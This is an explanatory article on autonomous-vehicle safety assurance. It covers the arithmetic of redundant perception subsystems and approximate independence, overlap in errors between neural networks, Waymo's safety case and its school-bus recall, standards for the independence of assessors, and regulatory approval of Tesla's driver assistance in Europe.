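Two subsystems cannot settle a disagreement by voting. Suppose each misses a real hazard once in 10,000 hours and reports a false one equally often, and that all these errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports a hazard, it misses a real one only about once in 100 million hours but brakes for a false one about once in 5,000 hours. If it brakes only when both report a hazard, it brakes for a false one about once in 100 million hours but misses a real one about once in 5,000 hours.

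Weast treats false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which sets out Mobileye's arithmetic, counts false alarms as safety failures because hard braking at high speed can cause a crash with the car behind. It therefore uses three subsystems and a majority vote, which makes both false alarms and missed detections rarer.

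A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake. But if three subsystems each draw the lane in a different place, there may be no majority. For such cases Mobileye uses a method called Primary-Guardian-Fallback:

1. The Primary proposes an answer, such as the position of the lane or a path for the car.
2. The Guardian checks whether that answer is valid.
3. If it is, the car uses it. If not, the car uses the Fallback's answer.

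This is similar to Simplex, except that the Fallback is another full self-driving system rather than a simple controller. In Mobileye's braking example, the camera is the Primary, radar the Guardian and lidar the Fallback, which gives the same result as a majority vote. The car can go wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. For instance, the Guardian might accept a bad answer from the Primary, or reject a good one when the Fallback's answer is bad. If each fails independently with probability ε, the whole system fails with probability at most about 3ε².

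*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a related design and says that BMW's production system, Personal Pilot L3, has a slightly more complicated architecture. The car switches to a safe fallback path when it breaks the safety limits calculated from at least two separate sensor channels.

By 2024 Mobileye had added a second safety requirement to its failure-rate target. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) calls for a system that fails no more often than human drivers do and that also eliminates "unreasonable risk". The developer must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Shashua gave an example of each in a 2025 talk, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*. A baby lying on the road is an unreasonable risk, and two simultaneous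 flat tyres are a reasonable one. Engineers can reproduce the first situation on a test track and fix the car's response. Mobileye relies on Primary-Guardian-Fallback for rare errors that nobody can predict, and the independence of these errors is also the hardest to check.

### The arithmetic of approximate independence

In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for no more than one dangerous sensing error in a billion hours. Testing a complete system to that standard would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. They instead propose testing each subsystem separately to a much lower standard and then combining the results.

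They do not require complete independence. They call two failures "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails).

If c is 1, the subsystems fail together no more often than independent ones would. If c is 10, they may fail together up to ten times as often. The condition sets only an upper limit because failing together less often than independence predicts does no harm.

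With three subsystems, a majority can be wrong only if at least two are wrong together, and there are three pairs. If each subsystem misses a hazard with probability at most p, and each pair misses it together with probability at most cp², the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to false alarms, so the total is at most 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ and a c of 1, p can be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in about 77,000 hours. This is how Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the data they need from about 10⁹ examples to about 10⁵. They give no value for c, but the reduction is this large only if c is small.

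Weast applies the same reasoning to two subsystems, each of which fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours. A failure counts only if it could lead to a crash, so missing an object in one video frame out of 60 might not matter. If the two subsystems are independent, they both fail in the same hour with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by the paper's own estimate of one injury crash in 50,000 hours of human driving, it is 2,000 times.

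Now suppose that 1% of each subsystem's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The probability that both fail becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or once in a million hours. This is 100 times as often as before, and almost all of it comes from the shared failures. A million cars that each drove for an hour a day would have such a failure every day instead of every 100 days. The second subsystem still makes dangerous failures 100 times rarer than one subsystem alone, and the pair is still 20 times better than Weast's human driver. But Weast uses exactly this rate, once in a million hours, as an example of one that society might not accept.

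Making each subsystem ten times more reliable makes joint failures 100 times rarer if the subsystems are independent, but only about ten times rarer if 1% of failures are shared. In the second case, the 2017 paper's c rises as the subsystems improve, from about 100 when each fails once in 10,000 hours to about 1,000 when each fails once in 100,000. An assessor therefore cannot measure c on an early version and apply it to a better one.

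The table shows how this changes the data requirement for the three-subsystem design. The last column gives the failure-free driving time needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a subsystem meets its limit.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for each subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures (c = 1) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 230,000 |
| c fixed at 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 million |
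| Each pair shares 1% of its failures | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 180 million |
| One system, no redundancy | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

### What the subsystems may share

Weather is the most obvious shared cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but they expect cameras to miss objects and lidar to report false ones as its light reflects off particles. Because they count misses and false alarms separately, they conclude that the errors are still likely to be approximately independent. They add that in heavy fog the lidar's false alarms would make the car drive slowly, so an emergency stop would not be dangerous.

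This is a reasonable argument from physics, but it includes no measurements, and fog could also make real objects harder for lidar to detect. Suppose that 1% of driving is in fog, that half of each subsystem's failures happen then, and that within fog the failures are unrelated. The two subsystems would fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent overall, for the reason that Eckhardt and Lee gave for software.

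*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) assessed a reference design for a driverless car under various sensor failures. The design had all the functions it needed, but in six cases its perception was inadequate in a particular direction. The worst case was judging the relative speed of objects ahead when the radars failed in city fog. The design passed under only four of 32 sets of rules for what the car should do after a failure, and one of those four required a safe stop whenever the cameras, the lidars or the radars failed. The design was not Mobileye's, but the results suggest that continuing to drive after losing one kind of sensor is harder to guarantee than Shashua implies.

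Developers can also deal with weather separately. In its worked example, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* assumes that the car monitors for extreme weather and, if it detects any, hands control to the driver or stops safely. This removes the worst conditions from the calculation if the weather monitor works.

Unusual scenes are harder to list in advance. If neither subsystem was trained on examples of a lorry lying on its side across the road, both may misjudge it even if their sensors receive a clear signal.

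The subsystems could also learn the same mistakes from their training labels. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe how Mobileye produces labels automatically, using powerful sensors such as a 360-degree lidar and large models that can look at what happened afterwards. If this process labels data for both subsystems and overlooks some kind of object, both can learn to miss it without tests revealing the problem, as two contouring models can.

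Finally, both subsystems feed the same planning rules. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modeled driving through intersections mathematically and found that the failure rate of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, had by far the largest effect on safety. In the model, perception works correctly nearly all the time, so most accidents happen when the car has seen the hazard and responds badly. The result depends on the values chosen for the model, but it shows how a second perception system might add little if planning is the weaker part.

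Mobileye aims for a driving policy that never causes an accident. Its formal driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, define safe distances that allow for other drivers' worst reasonable behaviour, rather than trying to predict what those drivers will do. The rules therefore depend on someone's judgement of what is reasonable.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), and the one behind takes half a second to react. If both can brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 15 metres is enough. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² and the one behind still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap must be about 26 metres. A planner that assumed 8 m/s² for both cars would accept the 15-metre gap, even if both perception subsystems measured it accurately.

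### Why independence is hard to measure

Mobileye says its approach needs tens of thousands of hours of validation data for each subsystem, compared with hundreds of millions of hours after each software update for a system with early fusion. Testing each subsystem separately can show how often it fails, but not how often both fail together. To learn that, engineers have to run both subsystems on the same drives and compare their failures.

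At one failure in 10,000 hours, a test of 50,000 hours would produce about five failures in each subsystem. If 1% of failures were shared, the chance of seeing even one joint failure would be only about 5%, so the test would almost certainly look the same whether or not the subsystems were independent.

The engineers would need about three million hours without a joint failure to rule out a 1% overlap with 95% confidence. They would need about 300 million hours to confirm the rate expected if the failures are independent, which is one joint failure in 100 million hours. Mobileye says early fusion requires the same amount of testing. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about redundant flight software.

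Mobileye has an unusual amount of data because it can use recordings from customers' driver-assistance systems covering billions of miles. But a recording from a car with only a camera cannot show what a lidar would have missed in the same place, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted in 2017 that few cars had lidar.

Engineers can learn more quickly by testing in conditions they expect to be difficult. Failures are more frequent in fog, so a few thousand hours of testing there might reveal a substantial overlap between the two systems' failures, and its cause. Engineers could then estimate the overlap's effect on ordinary driving from how often fog occurs. This method would not find shared causes that nobody thought to test.

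### Measurements on diverse neural networks

Researchers can measure overlap directly when networks make frequent errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested combinations of seven object-detection networks on 2,000 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In each image they counted the real objects and any false ones that the networks reported, and then calculated two measures:

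- **Coverage** is the average share of these objects that at least one network handled correctly, either by detecting a real object or by not reporting a false one.
- **Certainty** is the average share that every network handled correctly.

Coverage is the best result any method of combining the networks could achieve, and certainty is the worst. A large gap between them means the networks often disagree, so the choice of method matters.

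One network, YOLOv8n, reached 80.6% coverage. Adding a second network of a different design, RT-DETR, raised coverage to 90.4%. Using five different networks raised it to 95.6%, but certainty fell to 62.8%. Running YOLOv8n on five cameras in slightly different positions raised coverage only to 90.3%.

The two measures also show how much the errors overlap. For the FCOS and SSD networks, both were wrong on 7.1% of objects and at least one was wrong on 32.2%, so their average error rate was 19.6%. Independent networks with that error rate would both be wrong on about 3.8% of objects. The last column below gives the share of one network's errors that the other also made, averaged over the pair. For independent networks, this share would be about 20%.

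| Pair | Coverage | Certainty | Errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 92.9% | 67.8% | 36% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 90.4% | 72.6% | 52% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 84.2% | 70.2% | 69% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 85.5% | 76.8% | 77% |

FCOS and SSD had the least overlap of all 21 pairs, and two versions of YOLO had the most. Nagao and Machida conclude that networks with different designs cover each other's errors better. That was usually true, but SSD and YOLOv5n, which have different designs, had the lowest coverage of any pair.

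High coverage also does not easily lead to better results, because the car cannot determine which network is right. On mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, the best single network scored 0.588, the best pair or group of three scored 0.593, and a vote among four scored 0.609. With five cameras, keeping every detection reduced the score from 0.522 to 0.387, although coverage improved.

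These networks all processed ordinary camera images, so their errors probably overlap more than those of a camera and a lidar. The results are more relevant to redundancy within Mobileye's camera subsystem, where the company also uses different algorithms for important tasks, than to the benefit of adding radar and lidar. They also come from one simulated town.

TIGARS, a British and Japanese project, tested a self-driving golf cart that used a stereo camera and lidar. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the laboratory, the cart's network often mistook a printed picture of a car for a bed. The lidar was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it sometimes missed an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. Neither the network's low detection rate nor the blind-spot failure had appeared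 in the fully simulated tests.

TIGARS also examined the effect of retraining a neural network that classified records of computer network traffic as normal or as an attack. Retraining on more data raised its accuracy on 170,603 test cases from 97.7% to 99%. The retrained network corrected roughly 3,000 errors but got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right.

This is clearly an improvement for a single network, but whether it improves a redundant pair depends on which cases changed. If the camera network starts missing objects that the lidar also misses, the pair could become less safe even though the camera network has improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this on a camera and lidar, but they found similar new errors in groups of networks, and they advise developers not to assume that failures are independent. Mobileye can check a retrained subsystem's average accuracy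 with tens of thousands of hours of recordings, but checking that it still catches what the other subsystem misses could take millions of hours.

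## Waymo, Tesla and who assesses a self-driving safety case

To find out how often two perception systems fail together, an assessor needs recordings that usually only the manufacturer has. The same is true of most evidence about self-driving cars, so a safety case is worth more if someone other than the manufacturer can examine that evidence.

A self-driving safety case needs different evidence depending on whether a human is driving. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. The engineering society SAE International calls this Level 4, meaning that the system does all the driving within set limits and must stop safely by itself if something fails. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 driver assistance system that steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Waymo therefore has to show that its software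 is safe on its own, while Tesla has to show that its software is safe when combined with a driver, which depends on whether the driver is paying attention.

### How Waymo builds and approves its case

Waymo defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria the company uses to judge each new software release. Some concern the car's performance, such as its predicted collisions per million miles compared with human drivers, compliance with traffic rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the company's work, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the hazards.

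For each criterion in its safety case, Waymo argues that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows Waymo meets it. Waymo writes these arguments in tables. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo added two columns to the usual format to guard against confirmation bias. One lists the limits of the evidence, and the other records which alternatives the writers rejected and why.

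Approval of a release has three stages:

1. Each evaluation method has an owner, who recommends targets in advance and later reports how the release performed.
2. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets and decides on the release. It can also limit how many miles the cars may drive, in which cities, and how quickly the release reaches the whole fleet.

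The board weighs the twelve results by judgement, because Waymo does not think anyone can yet combine such different risks into one number. No criterion automatically overrides the others, although single events have sometimes blocked a release. The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets, so a reader cannot tell how good a result has to be.

Nearly everyone in this process works for Waymo. A team of safety experts who did not develop or run the evaluation methods writes the safety case. In-house specialists, including the owners of those methods, check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. IEEE's classification calls this internal verification. A board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams makes the final decision, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The engineering and product executives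 have an obvious interest in releasing the software.

### What the outside auditors examined

Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, in which staff respond to requests that cars send in ambiguous situations. The audits took several months. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies for writing claims, choosing evidence and keeping the case up to date, and interviewed staff to check that they followed these policies. For remote assistance, they reviewed training and visited the operation for several days.

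TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's safety case programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and content of such cases, and followed a best-practice guide from an industry consortium. It assessed Waymo's remote assistance against another of the consortium's guides. TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police and fire crews. When that review came out, Waymo's head of safety best practices said the company had "spent years informing industry best practices" (Waymo (2024)). Waymo had helped to shape the kind of guidance its outside auditors applied.

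These were audits of procedures. An auditor can confirm that Waymo sets a target for obeying traffic rules, tests each release against it and records the result, without repeating the test or judging whether the target is strict enough. Waymo's announcement mentions no independent test of how the cars drive. Favarò and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that well-made arguments do not imply a good driving system.

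### Who checked the school-bus fix

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation that October.

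Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Compliance with traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria, so the release had presumably passed a check that should have covered this.

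Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, its field safety committee ordered a fix on 30 October, and the company validated and installed it on every affected car by 17 November. The Safety Board then reviewed the problem, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said the fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

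The first outside check came from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas. By late January the school district had counted 23 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles, and a spokesperson said the passes had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026). The cameras record any vehicle that passes a stopped bus, so this evidence did not depend on Waymo's monitoring or its explanation of the fault.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The recall fixed a fault in how the software decided whether it was in the way, so it could not have prevented this.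 TÜV SÜD had recently audited the remote assistance programme, but an audit of training and procedures gives little evidence of how often staff give a wrong answer, or whether the car will act on one.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and determine what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA knew of happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

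This does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while NHTSA's investigation ran for almost a year after it. In an invented example with 20 incidents in the first two months and 40 in the next ten, two-thirds come after the fix, but the monthly rate falls from ten to four. An outsider would need the dates of the incidents and the distance the fleet drove in each period to calculate the real rate. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's public filing hides even the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but a citation requires someone to notice the violation and the police to act on it.

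The choice of benchmark matters too, because a robotaxi could break this law less often than human drivers do and still break it far too often for a school district. On 12 January, five other vehicles also passed the bus.

### Independence levels in ISO 26262 and UL 4600

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars, grades how separate a reviewer must be from the work under review. The levels, which Philip Koopman summarises in *Independence and Safety*, are:

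| Level | Who does the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | A different person from the author, if anyone reviews the work at all |
| I1 | A different person from the author, and the review is compulsory |
| I2 | Someone outside the team that did the work |
| I3 | Someone outside the department that did the work |

The required level of independence rises with the danger. For the most critical systems, the overall safety assessment needs I3, but even I3 allows the reviewer to work for the same company as the developers.

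Koopman, a safety engineer who helped write the standard UL 4600, criticizes these levels for assuming that the company will choose a competent reviewer and that only the reviewer's immediate colleagues might apply pressure. In his example, an assessor works for a head of engineering who will get a large bonus if the robotaxi launches on time and who threatens to dismiss the assessor for refusing to sign off. Moving the assessor to another department may not help much, because everyone up to the chief executive may need the launch to secure the next round of funding.

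He therefore defines a review as independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular answer, beyond their duty to use sound professional judgement. By this definition, an employee in a separate department is not independent if they hold share options worth millions that a delayed launch would make worthless. An outside panel of respected safety experts is not independent either if none of them understands machine learning.

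UL 4600, a US standard for the safety of autonomous products, turns much of this into requirements. As Koopman describes them, assessors must:

- disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to be competent
- have taken no part in the engineering
- have a management chain sufficiently separate from the design team's
- for life-critical systems, have their independence accredited by an external organisation.

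A consultant can therefore help a company prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but not both.

Waymo's internal reviewer might reach I3. Applying Koopman's definition would also require knowing the reviewer's pay, shareholding and line of management, which neither Waymo paper gives.

### Whether a "no" can stop a release

An independent finding also has to have consequences. Koopman asks whether a negative assessment blocks the release, becomes a list of problems to solve first, or is advice that managers can ignore. He also asks whether the assessor puts the assessment in writing, because a spoken warning leaves no record if something later goes wrong. He advises journalists to ask whether a company's advisory board has a veto.

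In his view, a veto changes managers' incentives because they have to put their effort into passing the assessment before they can launch. The danger is that they will instead pressure the assessor or look for a more lenient one, so a veto is useful only if the assessor is protected from both. In Waymo's published process, the Safety Board holds the veto, and neither the internal reviewer nor TÜV SÜD appears to have one.

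Some regulators issue a "letter of no objection", which is a weaker form of approval. They confirm that they have examined a safety case and are satisfied with it, but leave responsibility with the company. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *ISA WG Webinar 1* calls this reasonable in many ways, but warns that it can lead to weak regulation when pressure to put a system into service is strong.

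### The Nimrod adviser who did not read the reports

A qualified adviser from another company can still fail to check anything. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government appointed a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

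BAE Systems prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished in 2004, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

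QinetiQ was outside both the department and the company that did the work, so it would have satisfied I3. It also had plenty of engineering expertise, but nobody had made its role clear or made sure that it did its job. The people involved also assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for some 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork. A customer can guard against this by requiring the adviser to list the documents it read, the calculations it repeated and the hazards it questioned.

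### When independence costs competence or access

Some engineers think companies often make the opposite mistake of insisting on independence at the expense of knowledge. In October 2020 the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, supported a webinar called "Is independence an overrated virtue?" One participant, who had worked on the same system for 20 years, said that the only really competent people were "lost in the supply chain". This raised the question of how an assessor could use their knowledge without taking on their conflicts of interest. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, which ran the event, replied that contracts could protect such people's independence, but that there were "no 'free lunches'". It also pointed out that nobody regulates independent safety assessors in the UK.

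Self-driving cars are especially hard to assess independently because many of the people who understand a company's driving software work for that company and own shares in it. An outsider may not know which questions to ask, or may see only the results that the company selects. Regulators make a similar argument for delegating aircraft certification to manufacturers. Waymo made the same compromise by choosing an internal team. Favarò and colleagues say they wanted to balance outside best practice with knowledge of the company's own processes.

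The objection is stronger on competence than on access. A regulator or a contract can require a company to share its data with assessors, so outsiders need not be poorly informed. Competence takes longer to acquire, but the company's engineers can explain how the system works while outsiders decide what to test, run the tests and write the conclusion. The working group itself recommends that an assessment team have expertise in all the technologies a system uses.

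### Four legal routes in late 2026

The law in each place decides whether anyone outside the company has to be satisfied before a car goes on the road.

| Route | What it covers | Who decides beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | All new vehicles | The manufacturer |
| UK authorisation | Self-driving vehicles | The government |
| UN regulations | Particular kinds of assistance or automation | A national approval authority |
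| EU exemption | New technology that existing rules do not fully cover | One national authority, then a vote of EU countries |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. These standards cover features such as brakes and airbags, and none tests how well software drives. NHTSA does not approve models in advance, but it can investigate defects and order recalls, as in the school-bus case. Some states also require permits. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. The proposal would require every company to write a safety case, but would not by itself require an outsider to judge it.

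Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before people can use it that way. The Act sets the aim that these vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver. A draft Statement of Safety Principles adds detail, including expectations about traffic rules, hazards, weather and vulnerable road users. The transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). Without these, two assessors could apply the same principle and reach different answers.

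Robotaxi companies can also apply for a separate passenger-service permit. The government grants it, but in London, Transport for London, the city's transport authority, must consent. The London Assembly Transport Committee notes in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) that operators base their safety claims on studies in American cities. The committee remains unconvinced that the results will carry over to London's more complex roads. Hospitals faced the same problem with the Epic sepsis model, whose accuracy varied between sites.

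Under the UN system, a national authority approves a vehicle against a shared regulation, and other participating countries accept the result. The United States does not use this system for approvals. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, and Regulation 171 covers driver assistance. Regulation 157 and the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that Regulation 157 does not tie this baseline to the specific conditions in which the system will operate.

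In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It would require a safety case from the manufacturer, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests, and monitoring in service. Of the routes discussed here, this comes closest to requiring several kinds of evidence, although the manufacturer would still supply much of it.

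### Tesla's Dutch approval and the European vote

The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under Regulation 171. EU law allows other member states to recognise such an approval one by one. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the system by mid-June, although Tesla still had some tests to pass in Belgium (Shahan (2026), in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium*). By October it was legal in seven EU countries, according to Auto Bild's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*

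A committee of member states can extend the approval to the whole EU if at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65% of the population, vote in favour. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation that has campaigned against the approval, gives 15 December as a possible date in its *Q&A* (2026) and reports that the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports rapid approval. ETSC objected in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on a single national approval.

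If the other EU countries accept the Dutch assessment without examining the evidence themselves, the whole EU relies on the RDW's judgement, so the RDW's independence is important. *Tesla FSD in Europa* (Schröder, 2026) reports that internal emails show Tesla put pressure on the RDW during its review. This does not prove that the RDW gave way, but outsiders would need to see the review to judge.

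The approved system could at first exceed speed limits by up to 50%, which allowed it to drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In November the RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce this margin to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The original margin was itself one of the requirements, so verification could not have shown that it was too high, although anyone in the car could see the resulting speed on the speedometer.

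It is harder to observe whether drivers stay attentive. In September a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). The videos do not show how common this is, or how the European version would respond. But a sleeping driver cannot correct the software, and the safety argument for a Level 2 system depends on the driver doing so, much as Uber's depended on its operator.

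### What outsiders may see

Waymo publishes its methods and research on its crash record. It gives the safety case itself to regulators rather than publishing it, because the document often contains "sensitive and business-critical information", according to a company spokesperson quoted in an article reposted by The Verge Today. An outside researcher can therefore check whether Waymo's method is sensible and compare its reported crashes with other data, but cannot check whether the evidence for a particular release supports the company's claims.

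Tesla's evidence is less open. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. The article also describes two crashes in the United States in October 2025. In each, a Tesla with driver assistance engaged had stopped in a live motorway lane, another vehicle hit it, and the Tesla's driver died. In Tesla's reports to NHTSA, the crash description, software version and permitted operating area were redacted as confidential business information, so readers cannot tell why the cars stopped or whether a later update dealt with the cause. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Center for Auto Safety, November 2026), a podcast by a US consumer group, again criticised Tesla for seeking secrecy over safety filings.

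Companies have legitimate secrets, such as their source code and network designs. But an outsider needs only a few facts to calculate whether a fix reduced the failure rate: the incident count, date, software version and distance driven. These would reveal little about how the software works. For more sensitive material, a regulator could give an accredited assessor full access under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the assessor's conclusions and a list of what the assessor examined.
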